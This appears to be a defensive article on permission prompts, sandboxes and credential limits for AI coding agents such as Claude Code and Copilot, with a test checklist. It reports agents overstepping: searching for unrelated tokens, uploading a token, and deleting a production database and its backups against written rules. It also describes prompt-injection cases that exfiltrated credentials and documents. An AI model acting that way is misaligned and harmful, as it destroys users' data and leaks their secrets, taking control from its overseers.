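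Vendors are also automating the answers to permission prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start in auto mode unless the developer or an administrator has set another default. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, answers most prompts for the developer. GitHub (2026) made a similar option, assisted permissions, generally available on 26 October, but developers have to select it.

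A team that deliberately runs without a human check should keep a short written record of the credential, the operations covered, who agreed and when they will review the decision. If nobody can produce that record, it is safer to treat the missing check as an accident.

### Why a fortieth prompt adds little

The case for dropping the check is strongest for the 40 commits in the invented day. The coding agent needs little authority to make them, somebody can undo them, and a review catches mistakes before they reach customers. Prompting the developer for each commit would also add little protection if they soon stopped reading the prompts.

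Anthropic's data support this, at least for prompts that people answer with a click. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so someone who answered 40 a day would refuse about one. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people do read a request when it is rare and describes a decision that matters.

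The company also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

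Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about, so a developer guarding her own database may well do better than they did. The classifier also does worse on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for, or about nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

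The experiment compared a classifier with people who were present to answer. When the developer is away, a required touch stops every request, harmful or not. This does provide protection, but for commits, blocking legitimate requests does far more harm than it prevents.

### Anthropic's argument for a sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic proposed replacing most prompts with a boundary. Claude Code's sandbox uses features of the operating system to restrict each command and every program the command starts:

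1. Programs can write only inside the project folder.
2. Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which lets through requests to approved domains and asks the user about new ones.
3. Commands inside those limits run without a prompt. If Claude needs something beyond them, the user gets a request.

A sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked coding agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox by changing files.

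Anthropic reported that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal usage. It repeated the figure in May 2026 in *How we contain Claude across products*. Neither article gives the number of users, the period or the method. The figure is evidence that people were interrupted less, but not that sandboxing is safe, because it doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

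The safety argument depends on what the sandbox keeps out. By default, programs in the sandbox can read files outside the project, including a token in the home directory, and only the network limit prevents a hijacked coding agent from sending that token elsewhere. Credential proxies are better because they keep the credential outside the sandbox.

### GitHub Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's cloud agent uses a credential without confirmation every time it pushes. GitHub limits what that credential can do and puts people later in the process. A developer gives Copilot a task, and it returns a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main branch. GitHub describes these safeguards:

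1. Only users with write access can start Copilot, and it never receives comments from anybody else.
2. Copilot can push to a single branch, either a new one whose name starts with `copilot/` or the branch of the pull request where somebody mentioned it. It can't run `git push` itself.
3. Automatic tools check the code for vulnerabilities, harmful dependencies and exposed secrets.
4. GitHub Actions workflows don't run on the pull request until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".
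5. A person reviews and merges the work. Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the developer who requested it can't give a required approval.

By default, GitHub also limits Copilot's token to the repository where it is running. A bad push therefore does little harm, because it lands on a branch that nobody deploys.

In March 2026 GitHub let repository administrators remove step 4, though the step stayed on by default. Until then GitHub had treated Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code might be hostile. GitHub made the change because, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, waiting for a click delays the test results that Copilot and its reviewers need.

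Copilot can't directly read the secrets that a repository stores for GitHub Actions, but it may be able to use them if workflows run automatically. It can change a test, or the workflow file itself, and the workflow will run the new code with whatever token and secrets the job receives. GitHub warns that this "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access" to the repository or reach its secrets. A workflow that writes to the main branch would also get around the single-branch limit.

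Skipping the approval is reasonable in a repository whose pull-request workflows have a read-only token and no secrets. A team whose test job also holds a deployment password should move deployment into a separate job before skipping the approval.

Step 5 has also become easier to weaken. On 1 September 2026 GitHub introduced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's review count towards a repository's required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). An administrator can restrict it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. Agent Merge, a feature in GitHub's desktop app, can also complete a merge if the developer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026).

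Each option saves time and may be sensible where a merge changes nothing outside the repository. But a team that turns on several could end up with no person involved between the start of a task and the merge into the main branch, even if nobody decided on that.

### What "Verified" means when a service signs

GitHub marks a commit "Verified" when it can check the commit's signature. Copilot's commits have had this mark since April 2026. Copilot has no security key to touch, so a service signs its commits. According to *About commit signature verification*, GitHub accepts a bot's signature only if the request is authenticated as that bot and includes no custom author details.

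"Verified" on a Copilot commit therefore means that Copilot's service made the commit and nobody has altered it since, which is all that GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* claims. As with commits signed in a batch, the mark doesn't show that anybody read the change. GitHub lists the developer who requested the work as co-author, which records who started the task but not whether they agreed with the result.

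She can make GitHub show the difference by turning on vigilant mode for her account. GitHub then marks a commit "Partially verified" if she is an author but someone else signed it, because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". This should apply to Copilot's commits that name her as co-author.

GitHub also keeps the result of the check after somebody revokes the key, so a commit that an attacker signed with a stolen key stays "Verified". During a clean-up, the time of the check, shown when the reader hovers over the mark, is more useful than the mark itself.

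Before Copilot could sign commits, some teams had to choose between using the cloud agent and keeping their rules requiring signed commits. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a June 2025 blog post, argues for relaxing the rules on the grounds that reviews, code scanning and a secure build process do more than signatures, that GitHub signs the final merge anyway, and that Microsoft doesn't require signed commits. Its author had to turn off the requirement to accept Copilot's work, although Hutchings, who manages supply chain security at GitHub, had announced signing by default for all bots.

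The argument was reasonable for a team with strong reviews, but the post also contains the best evidence against it. Its author made a commit that appeared to come from Copilot, and only the missing "Verified" mark showed that it didn't. With the signing requirement off, anyone who can push to the repository can do the same. Teams have not needed to make this trade-off since April 2026, and those that relaxed the rule for Copilot can restore it.

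Until April, a rule requiring signed commits kept Copilot out of a repository entirely, so a team could assume that each commit was signed with a developer's key or by another approved bot. The rule now allows Copilot's commits, so other teams lost that assurance without changing a setting.

### What a later review can't catch

The main objection to running this way is that every use of the credential, including harmful ones, succeeds without anyone being asked. Anthropic notes that when hidden text in a web page leads a coding agent to misuse a token it already holds, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

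An agent's authority can also grow after someone approves it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The same month, GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that an organisation can share one secret with all its repositories, so a cloud agent that someone approved for a documentation repository may later hold a key to something else. According to GitHub, Copilot receives most of these secrets as environment variables, so the scripts it runs can read them.

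A code review covers only the changes in a pull request. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by email to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's tools store cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A code review would not have caught the theft because it changed no code, and the employee who started the session didn't notice the instruction either.

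A classifier that compares actions with the user's instructions helps little here, because the user gave the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have worked.

### Two accounts of credentials that nobody had to confirm

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for the car trade, lost its production database. Jer Crane, who runs the company, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (posted as lifeof_jer) that Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds with one request to Railway, its hosting provider.

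TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* reports that the coding agent encountered a credential that didn't match, searched for another, and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the coding agent listed the safety rules it had broken, so the written instructions had not stopped it.

Requiring a touch to use Crane's signing key or log in to Railway would not have prevented the deletion, because the stored token needed neither. If Railway had required a touch for that one request and described what it would delete, the deletion would have waited for a person. Such a request is rare and alarming enough that Crane would probably have read the description. A token that couldn't delete storage, or a backup in another account, would also have limited the damage, without needing anyone to respond.

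Anthropic describes, in general terms, cases from its internal log of misbehaviour by its models. In one, a coding agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

Requiring a touch at the database login would have blocked the database change until somebody approved it. It would not have prevented the upload, because reading a token from a file triggers no check. Only a credential the coding agent can't read, such as a key in hardware or a token held by a proxy, would have prevented the upload.

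### Conditions to test before running unattended

The tests below should use scratch data and the coding agent's own session. A team should repeat them each month and whenever somebody adds a secret, because the results go out of date.

1. **The coding agent can reach only the credentials somebody chose for it.** Put a fake token in an unrelated file outside the project and tell the coding agent to print it. If it can, a hijacked session could do the same with a real one. Then give it a task whose login fails, and read the transcript to see whether it goes looking for other credentials.

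2. **The sandbox can't fail silently.** Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a tutorial, recommends setting `failIfUnavailable` to true, so that Claude Code refuses to start if the sandbox can't run, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. It also blocks reading of the home directory outside the project. On a scratch Linux machine, remove bubblewrap, the program that the sandbox relies on, and start Claude Code. It should stop with an error.

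3. **Data can't leave.** Have the coding agent contact an address that isn't on the approved list. For Copilot, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command. Repeat the test from a setup step and from any connected MCP server (a program that gives the coding agent extra tools), because Copilot's firewall covers neither. Then try a permitted domain, by uploading a dummy file to a second account at a service on the list. Anthropic allowed its Cowork product to contact Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

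4. **Somebody can undo the work without the coding agent's help.** Restore last night's backup to a scratch database and time it. Then use the coding agent's credential to try to delete a scratch backup. The attempt should fail, or one mistake can destroy the data and the copy together.

5. **The people in the process are still there.** Have Copilot add a harmless line to a workflow file. The workflow should not run before somebody clicks the approval button. Have the developer who assigned the task try to approve the pull request, and request a review from Copilot too. In a repository that requires approvals, neither should make the pull request ready to merge unless the team has decided otherwise.

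6. **The coding agent can't loosen its own limits.** Have it propose a change to its configuration file. GitHub recommends listing such files in `CODEOWNERS`, which names the people responsible for them, and requiring their review. The pull request should wait for one of those people.

7. **A refusal ends the attempt.** Ask the coding agent, in a run with no one watching, to do something its rules forbid. In auto mode Claude Code tries safer routes first, and after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, an unattended run stops. Check that it does, and that somebody gets a message, since otherwise the developer may find out hours later that the remaining work never started.

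8. **Somebody would notice misuse.** Use the coding agent's credential from another machine for a harmless request, without warning the colleague who watches the logs, and time how long it takes before she asks about it. A separate machine identity makes this much easier, because requests under the developer's own name look like her normal work. Then time the revocation, as for the GitHub App token in the previous section. The two times together show roughly how long a thief could use the credential.
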